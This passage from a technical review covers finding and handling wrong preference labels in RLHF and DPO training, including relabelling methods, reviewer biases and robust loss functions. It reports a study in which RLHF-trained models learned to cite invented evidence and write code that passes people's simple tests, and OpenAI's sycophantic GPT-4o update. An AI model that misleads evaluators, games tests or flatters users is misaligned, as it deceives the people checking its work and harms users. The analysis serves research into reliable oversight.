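Xu and colleagues claim that RLTHF matches full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the effort. Models trained with DPO did better with RLTHF labels than with a full set of "human" labels. On HH-RLHF, the trained model beat its starting model 58.1% of the time with RLTHF labels and 55.7% with "human" labels. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%.

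However, the experiment took its human labels from the existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and Xu and colleagues had altered some of them. They believed that many of the original labels were wrong and that RLTHF would tend to select exactly those pairs, so they trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label it contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels both as the human answers and as the truth.

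The alterations may have improved the data. On HH-RLHF, DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the altered ones. But the altered labels all agreed with one reward model's ranking, which made them more consistent than real preferences, so the experiment mainly tested how well a second reward model could reproduce the first one's rankings. The 6 to 7% also excludes the work of the people who originally labelled every pair, which the altered labels depended on. People who read only the most doubtful pairs would probably disagree often, whereas the stored labels were as reliable on those pairs as on any others. RLTHF might still save a great deal of work, but the claim that it matches human annotation needs to be tested with people.

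The choice of pairs seems to explain only part of RLTHF's advantage over random selection. On HH-RLHF, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection did, but it also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful pairs. The random version seems to have added its human labels to GPT-4o's without taking either step.

Another experiment suggests that repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful pairs matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues started with GPT-4o mini's labels for a quarter of HH-RLHF and, over five rounds, used human labels for a fifth of those pairs. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% with the full method, but only to 75.8% without those two steps, because the remaining wrong labels outweighed the corrections.

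### Focusing human relabelling on FOLIO and MALLS

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM's verdicts to decide which examples people should check first. FOLIO and MALLS pair English text with translations into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every human is mortal". Two reviewers checked 275 FOLIO examples and 100 MALLS examples and found that 42.5% of the FOLIO formulas and 42% of the MALLS formulas were wrong.

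An LLM then judged each original formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and wrote a replacement unless it judged the formula right. The review order began with a few outputs that the software couldn't read, followed by the uncertain cases, because they were the least accurate, then the formulas judged wrong, and finally those judged right. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, accuracy reached 90% after review of 20% of the FOLIO examples and 5% of the MALLS examples. Reaching 90% by reviewing the original datasets in random order would have required reviewing 76% of the examples in either one.

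Most of the improvement on MALLS must have come from replacement formulas that the LLM wrote and nobody checked, rather than from choosing the right examples to read. Reviewing five examples out of 100 can correct at most five formulas, which would raise accuracy from 58% to 63% and leave the other 27 points to the unchecked replacements. A fairer comparison starts with new formulas from the same LLM and reviews them in random order. That required reviewing 61% of the examples for FOLIO and 29% for MALLS, so the verdicts still saved a lot of reading.

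Brunello and colleagues simulated the review with a perfect annotator who corrects every wrong formula. A real reviewer would miss some errors, particularly if a plausible replacement was already in place. The choice of judge made a large difference. With GPT-4o-mini in its best configuration, reaching 90% required reviewing 46% of the FOLIO examples and 37% of the MALLS examples. Reading the longest examples first, which requires no judge, did much worse than following the judge's verdicts.

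Replacements that nobody reads can also damage good data. As a control, Brunello and colleagues ran the procedure on 213 logic exercises whose formulas were already correct, and the replacements lowered accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. In a dataset with very few errors, the procedure could do more harm than good.

The verdicts were reliable partly because Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas, whereas Luo and colleagues' method flagged 11 to 13% of unflipped pairs. Judging whether a formula matches a sentence is usually more clear-cut than judging which of two responses is better. Brunello and colleagues advise checking a small sample before relying on the verdicts for a new dataset or judge.

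### When the flags share the labels' errors

A model trained on wrong labels may learn to reproduce them. In the programming example, a reward model could fit all 10,000 programming labels by learning that more comments are better. Its predictions would then match all of those labels, and every flagged pair would come from the other 50,000. Reviewers who read only flagged pairs could correct hundreds of errors without finding the largest group of errors.

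The flags can even pick out correct labels and miss wrong ones. Suppose the judge chose the program with more comments in nine out of ten programming pairs, and the exceptions were unrelated to quality. The reward model would flag the exceptions as likely errors, although 60% of them would be correct. RLTHF might reverse some of these labels without anyone reading them.

In simulations by Luo and colleagues, flags helped little with this kind of error. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a lopsided distribution, their method reduced the error in the learned direction only from 34 degrees to 32.

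Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confirm its own early mistakes. They tried training with ordinary DPO for the first 30% of the run, instead of 7%, before correcting any labels. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734. This is mildly reassuring about early mistakes, but a longer start wouldn't help with a bias that runs through the labels. They list shared systematic errors as a limitation.

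Repeating the cycle doesn't solve the problem either. When Xu and colleagues ran RLTHF for five rounds on HH-RLHF without any human labels, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. Their full procedure includes a check of the pairs the reward model is most confident about, where shared errors would be hidden, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 40 pairs for a quarter of HH-RLHF. That check would reveal whether the LLM had misunderstood the whole task, but it could easily miss a fault limited to one type of prompt.

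Flags are more independent of the labels if the reward model is trained on one half of the data and used to flag pairs in the other half, because it can't memorize the labels it is checking. This helps find isolated mistakes, but not biases that both halves share. A reward model trained on different data is better, unless its annotators had the same preferences as the original annotators.

Reviewers therefore still have to read some pairs at random. If they use 500 of their 3,000 readings on a random sample, they can expect to find about 75 errors, 50 of them among the 83 or so programming pairs. They can also check how many of those 75 errors the program had flagged. If it flagged only 23, then reading even every flagged pair would miss about 70% of the errors in the dataset.

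## Running the human review

Reviewers should read the flagged pairs and the random ones in a single shuffled list, without knowing which are which. Someone who knows that a program flagged a pair will expect to find a mistake in it. The other steps of a careful review guard against different errors:

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Written rubric with worked examples | Reviewers apply different standards, or let one general impression decide every rating |
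| Stored scores hidden | Reviewers confirm whatever score is already there |
| Responses in random order | A habit of preferring the first or second response favors one model or one label |
| Search engines, code execution and other permitted tools | Reviewers accept false statements that sound right |
| Second reader who works independently | One reader's slips and quirks decide the result |
| Rule for settling disputes | The more senior or more stubborn reader wins |
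| Option to mark a pair as undecidable | Coin tosses enter the data as preferences |

The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

### From the rubric to the verdict

A rubric is most useful for awkward cases. For the February question, it could include the response that gives 28 days for a false reason, the score it should get, and a sentence explaining why.

Each criterion needs examples too, because reviewers find it hard to judge criteria separately. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check model responses for ten kinds of error. As an attention check, they included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. A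 bad first impression had probably affected the other ratings. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators as a partial remedy, but they did not test it.

Written reasons help the second reader see whether a disagreement is about facts or taste. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, had more than 50 annotators score and rank responses about images and videos and explain their scores and rankings. Eight experts checked the work periodically, and annotators redid poor samples. Image questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each on average, so 3,000 of them would take more than 400 hours.

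The best evidence for hiding stored scores comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), in which 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw tags suggested by an LLM and others saw none. Those who saw suggestions largely adopted them, which significantly changed the resulting labels. They mostly reported more confidence in their answers, but they were no faster. In the main dataset, they took 66 to 91 seconds per quote, compared with 54 for workers without suggestions, although they spent some of that time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

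The LLMs appeared more accurate when the researchers graded them against the influenced labels. Reviewers who can see the stored scores would probably make a dataset look better in the same way. The experiment doesn't show that the influenced labels were worse, since many quotes had several defensible labels.

The value of extra readers is easy to calculate if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each reader picks the wrong response in 20% of clear-cut pairs. If two readers judge every pair and a third decides when they disagree, the error rate falls to 10.4%, with an average of 2.3 readings per pair. A majority of five, the rule Schroeder and colleagues used, lowers it to 5.8% but requires five readings per pair. The third reader shouldn't see the first two verdicts, and kappa should be based on the answers readers gave before any discussion.

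Reviewers also need a way to handle pairs with no winner. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* discarded such pairs, including some in which both responses asked the user to clarify a vague question in slightly different words. The *MM-RLHF* annotators kept such cases by editing them. They wrote a correct response if all were equally bad, and added deliberate errors to one if all were equally good. This saves data, but the added errors may be cruder than those models really make, and a reward model could learn to detect signs that an error was planted.

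### Skywork-Reward-V2

The company Skywork AI combined human review with LLM labelling on an unusually large scale. It collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used them to train a series of reward models. It began with 80,000 pairs from an earlier dataset, then ran eight rounds of the following steps:

1. An LLM describes each pair. It gives the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, what a good response needs, and a guideline for judging that particular pair.
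2. People check some of the pairs and correct the descriptions. The result is the "gold" set.
3. A reward model trains on pairs that LLMs have labelled, and the gold set tests it.
4. A program looks for unchecked pairs that resemble the gold pairs the reward model finds difficult. It fetches up to eight for each gold pair that the model ranks wrongly. For a correct ranking, it fetches up to four if the model was 60% confident and one if it was 90% confident.
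5. Several LLMs label the new pairs and combine their votes. Their prompt includes similar gold pairs as examples.

Annotators could use search engines and LLM assistants, but they could not let an LLM make the decision. They had to check facts with a search engine. For code, they had an LLM run the program.

Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total, at $0.10 to $0.70 each.

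Nobody read the remaining tens of millions of pairs during curation. The team trained a second reward model on the gold set alone. A pair could stay if both this model and either the best reward model from the eight rounds or the LLM judges agreed with its original label. In all, 26 million pairs remained. People later checked random samples and agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models had kept and 92% of the proposed reversals. When two older reward models did the filtering together, the figures were 71% and 60%.

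### Separating human review from data size

More data didn't explain the improvement. The team trained reward models on the pairs accumulated by each round, with and without human guidance, and compared their average benchmark scores:

| Training data | Start | After round 4 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by LLMs and a reward model, without people | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
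| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Eight rounds of extra data with the original labels added only 2.2 points, and another 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing. Filtering without people added 2.0 points by the last round, and human guidance added 4.8 more. The 4.8 points reflect both the labels people wrote and the use of those labels as examples for the LLM judges. In another test, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

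The review method seems to have mattered a great deal. In an experiment on the first round, the starting reward model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also saw the LLM's description of each pair, and to 74.2 when they followed the full protocol with external tools. Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets before the review already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided reading could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol probably isn't.

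### People and LLM judges compared

The Skywork team also labelled the gold pairs again in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the original human ones:

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLMs guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs guided by people, with targeted retrieval of similar gold pairs | 93% | 84% |

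This comparison doesn't show that guided LLMs are more accurate than people, because the benchmark is the team's own human labels, which annotators wrote with LLM assistants. LLMs had also judged many of the objective responses in advance to save time. If the LLMs misled the annotators on some pairs, the benchmark labels for those pairs are wrong, so a guided LLM that repeats the mistake is scored as right and a person working without LLM tools who avoids it is scored as wrong.

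Retrieval also shows the LLM how the same small team judged similar pairs, so it learns their tastes as well as the facts. On subjective pairs, the 84% figure mainly measures how well the LLM imitates that team. That may be what a developer wants, but it doesn't show that the LLM is right. For objective pairs, an independent answer key, such as a thorough set of tests for code, would be a fairer benchmark.

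The first two rows still show that agreement was 12 points lower on subjective pairs than on objective ones for LLMs alone, but only 5 points lower for people. Human reading therefore seems to add most on subjective pairs, although the team prioritized objective ones.

The gap between people and LLMs may since have narrowed. The team's LLM judges, including newer ones added in the final stage, together averaged 86.0 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 85.7 for the main eight-billion-parameter reward model. Today's LLMs are stronger still, so the 75% and 63% are poor estimates of what a current judge would achieve.

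### Reviewers and confident answers

Readers can also share a bias, and adding more readers won't remove it. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also checked a sample of the responses themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response was assertive. They reported more factual errors than usual in the cautious responses, although the researchers found fewer.

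The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their check wasn't strictly unbiased. Overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness, but good responses may simply tend to be more assertive. In their overall ratings, crowdworkers gave factual errors much less weight than refusals to answer, so a single preference label can hide a false statement even when the annotator has noticed it.

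Training on such judgements could make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with rewards meant to resemble human approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer was produced before or after the training.

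The training made people approve more of the models' answers, but it barely increased the share of answers that were correct. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programming task, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to cite selective or invented evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

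The reading task was very hard for the reviewers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, roughly 15 minutes' reading. Each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Even before the training, the reviewers were wrong more than 40% of the time.

Later work casts doubt on the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. They fixed these problems for one of the three setups, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell disappeared. When they restored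 the cuts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and still didn't fall as the reward rose.

In a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original team replies that such cuts are common where computing power is limited, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second argument fits many real reviews fairly well, but a developer could have removed much of the incentive to mislead by giving the reward model the passage. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that timed reviewers accepted more wrong answers still stands, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

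### Careless annotators and borrowed answers

Annotators who are tired or paid by the item may stop reading carefully. An easy check is to pair a response with one that answers a different prompt, as Hosking and colleagues did. Their crowdworkers rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time. This check catches annotators who don't read at all, but those who skim can still pass it.

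Comparing an annotator's labels with an expert's is a surprisingly weak way to detect carelessness. Suppose a careful annotator and an expert agree on only 65% of pairs because many pairs are a matter of taste. An annotator who reads 80% of the pairs and guesses on the rest at random would still agree with the expert on 62%. Liu and colleagues calculate that in three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check about 100 to 500 labels per annotator to detect this kind of carelessness reliably. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's labels, and checking them may take so long that the expert could do the annotation instead.

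Liu and colleagues suggest showing annotators some of the same pairs twice. If a careful annotator repeats the same choice 95% of the time, one who reads only 80% of the pairs will repeat it 86% of the time. This nine-point gap is much easier to detect than the three-point gap with an expert. But the method measures only consistency, so it would miss an annotator who always picks the longer response. Reversing the order of the responses the second time would at least expose someone who always picks the first.

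They also study how to pay annotators for consistency. In their model, a single bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises steadily with measured consistency both fall short of what a company could achieve if it could observe effort directly. Checking four times as many labels cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size with steadily rising pay, but only to slightly under half with the single bonus. This is a theoretical result, and real annotators might respond to either scheme by adopting a simple rule that is easy to repeat.

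Bonuses can also discourage people from admitting they are unsure. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one given with full confidence, and $2 for "unsure". Someone who had no idea could therefore expect $5 on average by guessing and claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, but a review that lets people mark pairs as undecidable should not pay them less for doing so than for guessing.

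Some annotators pass the work to an LLM. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers used one for a summarizing task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Programs that detect machine-written text can't catch this when the answer is only "first" or "second".

Their alternative is to have an LLM answer the same questions, then check whether an annotator's answers contain any information that the LLM's do not. For example, an LLM might prefer the first response in all of a set of 100 pairs, while other annotators prefer the second in 30 of them. An annotator who copies the LLM always answers "first", which matches a colleague's answer on the same pair 70% of the time and the colleague's answer on a different pair from the set also 70% of the time. The score is the difference between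 these two rates, so the copier scores zero. A careful annotator who also chooses "second" in 30 pairs, mostly the same ones as the colleague, might match the colleague on 85% of the same pairs and 58% of different ones, for a score of 0.27.

They tested this with simulated cheats on real data from two subjective labelling tasks. It worked best when the cheat and the checker used the same LLM, but a real team would have to guess which LLM a cheat had used. It's also much less reliable against people who form their own opinion and then adjust it to match the LLM's. Honest annotators with unusual tastes would get low scores too, so a low score is a better reason to check someone's work than to withhold their pay.

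### Using AI critiques

One way to address reviewers' errors is to give them LLM-written critiques that point to possible faults in each response, such as a step that doesn't follow or a quotation that isn't in the source. Unlike a suggested score, a critique contains claims that a reviewer can check. Argilla's staff discovered UltraFeedback's false 10s through GPT-4's critiques. In the Skywork experiment, the largest gain came when reviewers had access to LLM assistants and other tools, but the team didn't separate the effect of the assistants from that of search engines and the written protocol.

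Critiques can also mislead reviewers. GPT-4's critiques in UltraFeedback listed weaknesses even in good responses, so a reviewer who sees a critique of only one response may mark it down unfairly. A fluent critique may also persuade reviewers to abandon a good choice, as may have happened with some people in the MT-Bench study.

It makes sense for reviewers to record their own verdict first, then read critiques of both responses with any scores removed, check the claims, and record a second verdict. Comparing both verdicts with an expert's on a small sample would show whether the critiques help. The model that writes the critiques should be different from the one that assigned the original scores.

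### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

Even a good review does little good if nobody acts on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

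A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favor agreeable answers.

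Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small group of users. The model did well on the automatic tests and the users seemed to like it, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. Some of the staff who tested the model said its behavior felt slightly off. They didn't specifically identify flattery, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

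The user trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had gone into the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't come from user ratings.

OpenAI has since said that behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative and the measurements look good. Reviewers of a scored dataset need similar authority, and the team should decide before the review starts who can hold back the data or the model.

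Delaying a release until someone has investigated any unexplained doubt is more practical than letting every doubt stop it. Stopping every time could block good updates, though OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. For GPT-4o, people could have compared the old and new versions on conversations in which the user was angry, mistaken or about to do something rash.

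## Correcting, removing or discounting suspect scores

A developer with a list of suspect scores can correct them, drop them, give them less weight, or keep them all and train with a loss that allows for errors.

| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the score | Good evidence of the right score, usually from a person who has read the example | A mistaken correction turns a right label into a wrong one |
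| Drop the example | Flags that pick out much less reliable labels | Difficult examples and minority views disappear along with the mistakes |
| Give it less weight | An estimate of how reliable each score is | The estimate repeats the mistakes of the model that made it |
| Change the loss | An estimate of the overall error rate | Systematic errors stay in the data |

The choice depends mainly on how often the flags are right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 preference pairs have the wrong label. A program flags 30% of the wrong labels and 12% of the right ones, roughly the rates that Luo and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback. That makes 60 wrong labels and 96 right ones, so only 38% of the flags are correct. The rule for random flips, that n pairs with a flip rate of e carry about as much information as n(1 − 2e)² correct pairs, then gives:

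| Treatment of the 156 flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Equivalent in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1,000 | 200 | 360 |
| Reverse their labels | 1,000 | 236 | 279 |
| Drop them | 844 | 140 | 377 |
| Keep them at a third of the weight | 1,000 | 200 | 385 |

Reversing labels helps only when more than half of the flags are right. Skywork AI's reversals improved its reward models, and people who checked a sample of the reversals agreed with 92% of them. Dropping flagged pairs can help even when the flags are less accurate. In this example, dropping the pairs is better than keeping them as long as more than about a third of the flagged labels are wrong. Reducing the pairs' weight is slightly better than dropping them.

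The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally useful for training, which is often untrue of the pairs a filter removes. *When Data is the Algorithm* describes a mixture of five preference datasets that kept only pairs with good prompts, high rewards and a preference order that a reward model confirmed. Information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of the mixture, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO, its largest source, and reasoning prompts made up 5.8%, compared with 19.0%. Models trained on the mixture were slightly worse at following instructions and writing code than those trained on TuluDPO. Adding back 20,000 pairs, including 3,000 with prompts of only average quality, more than made up the loss.

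A reward model trained on everyone's votes will favor the majority view, so minority views are easily lost. Before dropping any labels, it helps to count the share the filter would remove from each task and each annotator. Storing the old score next to the new one makes a correction easy to undo.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Some losses need no flags, only an estimate e of the flip rate for the whole dataset. Write L(label) for a pair's ordinary DPO loss and L(reverse) for its loss with the two responses swapped. Label smoothing, known here as conservative DPO or cDPO, takes a weighted average:

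cDPO loss = (1 − e) · L(label) + e · L(reverse)

Robust DPO, or rDPO, comes from *Provably Robust DPO* and subtracts the second term instead:

rDPO loss = [(1 − e) · L(label) − e · L(reverse)] / (1 − 2e)

For a pair that the model ranks correctly with a reward gap of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.313 if the stored label is right and 1.313 if it is wrong. With a flip rate of 20%, the rDPO loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6, or −0.02, for the right label and (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6, or 1.65, for the wrong one. Over many such pairs, the average rDPO loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31. This matches the ordinary loss for the right label, so on average rDPO trains as if every label were right.

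cDPO does the reverse. Its loss equals the average DPO loss after a second round of random flips at rate e. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, smoothing at 20% has the effect of 32% flips, and the learned preference shrinks further. What smoothing does prevent is the memorizing of single labels, because its loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39 and rises again beyond it.

rDPO has no such brake. At a 20% flip rate it adds a third to the weight that DPO gives every pair, so even a pair the model has fitted perfectly keeps pulling. Wrong labels pull harder too. The errors cancel if the model has to average over many similar pairs, but not if it is large enough to memorize each one.

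The correction also needs a good estimate of the flip rate. Return to the example in which annotators prefer response A 90% of the time and 20% of labels flip, so that A wins 74% of the stored labels. With enough data, rDPO learns a probability of (0.74 − e) / (1 − 2e), where e is the rate the developer assumes:

| Assumed flip rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned probability that A wins | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Above 1 |
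| Learned reward gap | 1.05 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 3.89 | No limit |

An estimated error rate that is too low leaves some of the shrinkage in place, and one that is too high makes the gap grow without limit. If reviewers find 40 errors in a random sample of 200, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 15% to 26%, and at 26% the learned probability has already reached 1. The proofs in *Provably Robust DPO* assume that the rate is known, but the paper suggests tuning it on held-out data in practice.

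The method breaks down as the flip rate approaches 50%. Dividing by 1 − 2e multiplies the loss by 5 at a flip rate of 40% and by 50 at 49%, so chance imbalances in the labels outweigh everything else. At 50%, the formula would divide by zero.

Correcting for a single error rate can't fix systematic errors either. In the earlier example where annotators chose the wrong response in 60% of pairs with long responses, the overall error rate was 10%. Correcting for 10% would lower the learned probability for the better long response from 0.40 to 0.375, making the mistake worse. Noise corrections for RLVR had a similar problem when reference answers were wrong.

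*Provably Robust DPO* trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from pairs with 40% of labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels and the final scores. The average score was 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO, which smooths the labels. With rDPO it was 0.99, the same as DPO reached with correct labels. The test suited rDPO well because the flips were random and it left out pairs with nearly equal scores. Smoothing did help when a separate reward model learned from the flipped labels. The average score after reinforcement learning was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss.

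### The unbiased losses

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, a paper at the ICML conference, put the correction inside the logarithm:

loss = −log[ (exp(gap) + a) / (exp(gap) + 1) ], where a = e / (1 − e)

The gap can come from a reward model or from DPO's implicit rewards, and the version that uses implicit rewards is called UDPO. When e is 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss.

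The main difference from the other losses is how hard a contradicted label pulls. This table gives the weight on one pair at an assumed flip rate of 20%, where a negative gap means that the model's ranking contradicts the label:

| Gap | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |

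UDPO gives the most weight to pairs that are difficult for the model and almost none to labels that the model strongly contradicts. This protects training from obviously swapped labels. However, it would also ignore a correct label if the model were confidently wrong, for example because it started with a strong bias toward long answers.

Apart from a constant, the loss is the negative log-probability of the stored label when labels flip at random. *Provably Robust DPO* had already described this loss in 2024 but rejected it because its average differs from the loss on correct labels. With the right flip rate and enough data, both losses lead to the same preferences, which weakens that objection.

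Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, and advise setting it high. But the proof assumes that the correct preference is always unanimous. If seven of ten annotators honestly prefer one goldfish poem and the developer assumes a flip rate of 30% or more, this loss will still push the model towards unanimity. They justify high settings by claiming that 20 to 40% of real preference pairs are noisy, a figure that came mostly from measurements of disagreement. A developer who follows their advice may therefore be training the model to ignore real differences of opinion.

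### Estimating how reliable each label is

Three newer methods try to tell the labels apart. All of them use the model in training as their source of evidence.

*RE-PO*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training the model with those probabilities as weights. For example, suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time and the model assigns one of their labels a 27% chance of being correct. By Bayes' rule, the label is correct with probability 0.8 × 0.27 / (0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73), or about 60%. If the model had assigned it a 73% chance, the result would be 92%. *RE-PO* proves that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, which is a demanding condition for a model that is learning from the same labels.

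PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, gives each label three weights, for being correct, flipped or a tie. The weights depend on how many standard deviations the pair's reward gap is above or below the average gap. With equal starting weights and neutral settings, a pair whose gap is 1.5 standard deviations below average would get a flipped weight of 91%. The method trains on the reversed label in proportion to the flipped weight, and keeps the two rewards close together in proportion to the tie weight. When none of the three weights is clearly the largest, it uses ordinary DPO.

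Because PLC-DPO compares each pair's gap with the average gap, it can treat a pair as probably flipped even when the model ranks it as the label does. For example, if the average gap is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, it would treat a pair with a gap of 0.5 as probably flipped because that gap is 1.5 standard deviations below average.

Luo and colleagues avoid this in RW-DPO by measuring from zero. Each pair gets a weight w, and the probability of the stored label is w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the label is right. At a weight of 1 the label counts in full, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction contradicts the label by more than a set amount. In their language-model experiments, suspect labels kept weights above 0.5, so the method discounted labels without reversing any.

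### Results against plain DPO

Luo and colleagues also tried these methods in their UltraFeedback experiment with randomly flipped labels, again comparing them with a model trained by DPO on the original labels. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate as an input.

| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
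| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, as the second round of shrinkage would predict. At 20% flips, where smoothing has the effect of 32% flips, its win rate of 36.6% is close to DPO's at 30%.

*RE-PO* reports that its modifications to four standard losses, including DPO, improved AlpacaEval 2 win rates by up to 7.0%. The method did less well in Cho and colleagues' tests. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the average win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 49.2% for RE-PO, 55.5% for rDPO and 60.5% for PLC-DPO. When 30% of labels were flipped, win rates on the 80 Vicuna questions against DPO trained on the original labels were 38.8% for RE-PO, 26.9% for rDPO and 61.9% for PLC-DPO. Cho and colleagues designed PLC-DPO, so an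 independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Luo and colleagues' results partly provide one.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and the starting model as the opponent, which makes the win rates higher. Their results for Llama-3.2-3B at 0, 20 and 40% added flips were:

| Method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8% | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3, 80.2, 70.9% | 69.6, 61.0, 57.0% |
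| IPO | 85.6, 89.3, 80.0% | 86.5, 80.3, 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0, 89.3, 84.4% | 85.9, 83.5, 77.3% |
| UDPO | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6% | 86.3, 85.3, 77.2% |

On these two datasets, UDPO performs slightly better than rDPO and much better than DPO. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model won 74.3% of comparisons when trained with UDPO, 72.1% with rDPO and 65.4% with DPO.

### PrefCleanBench

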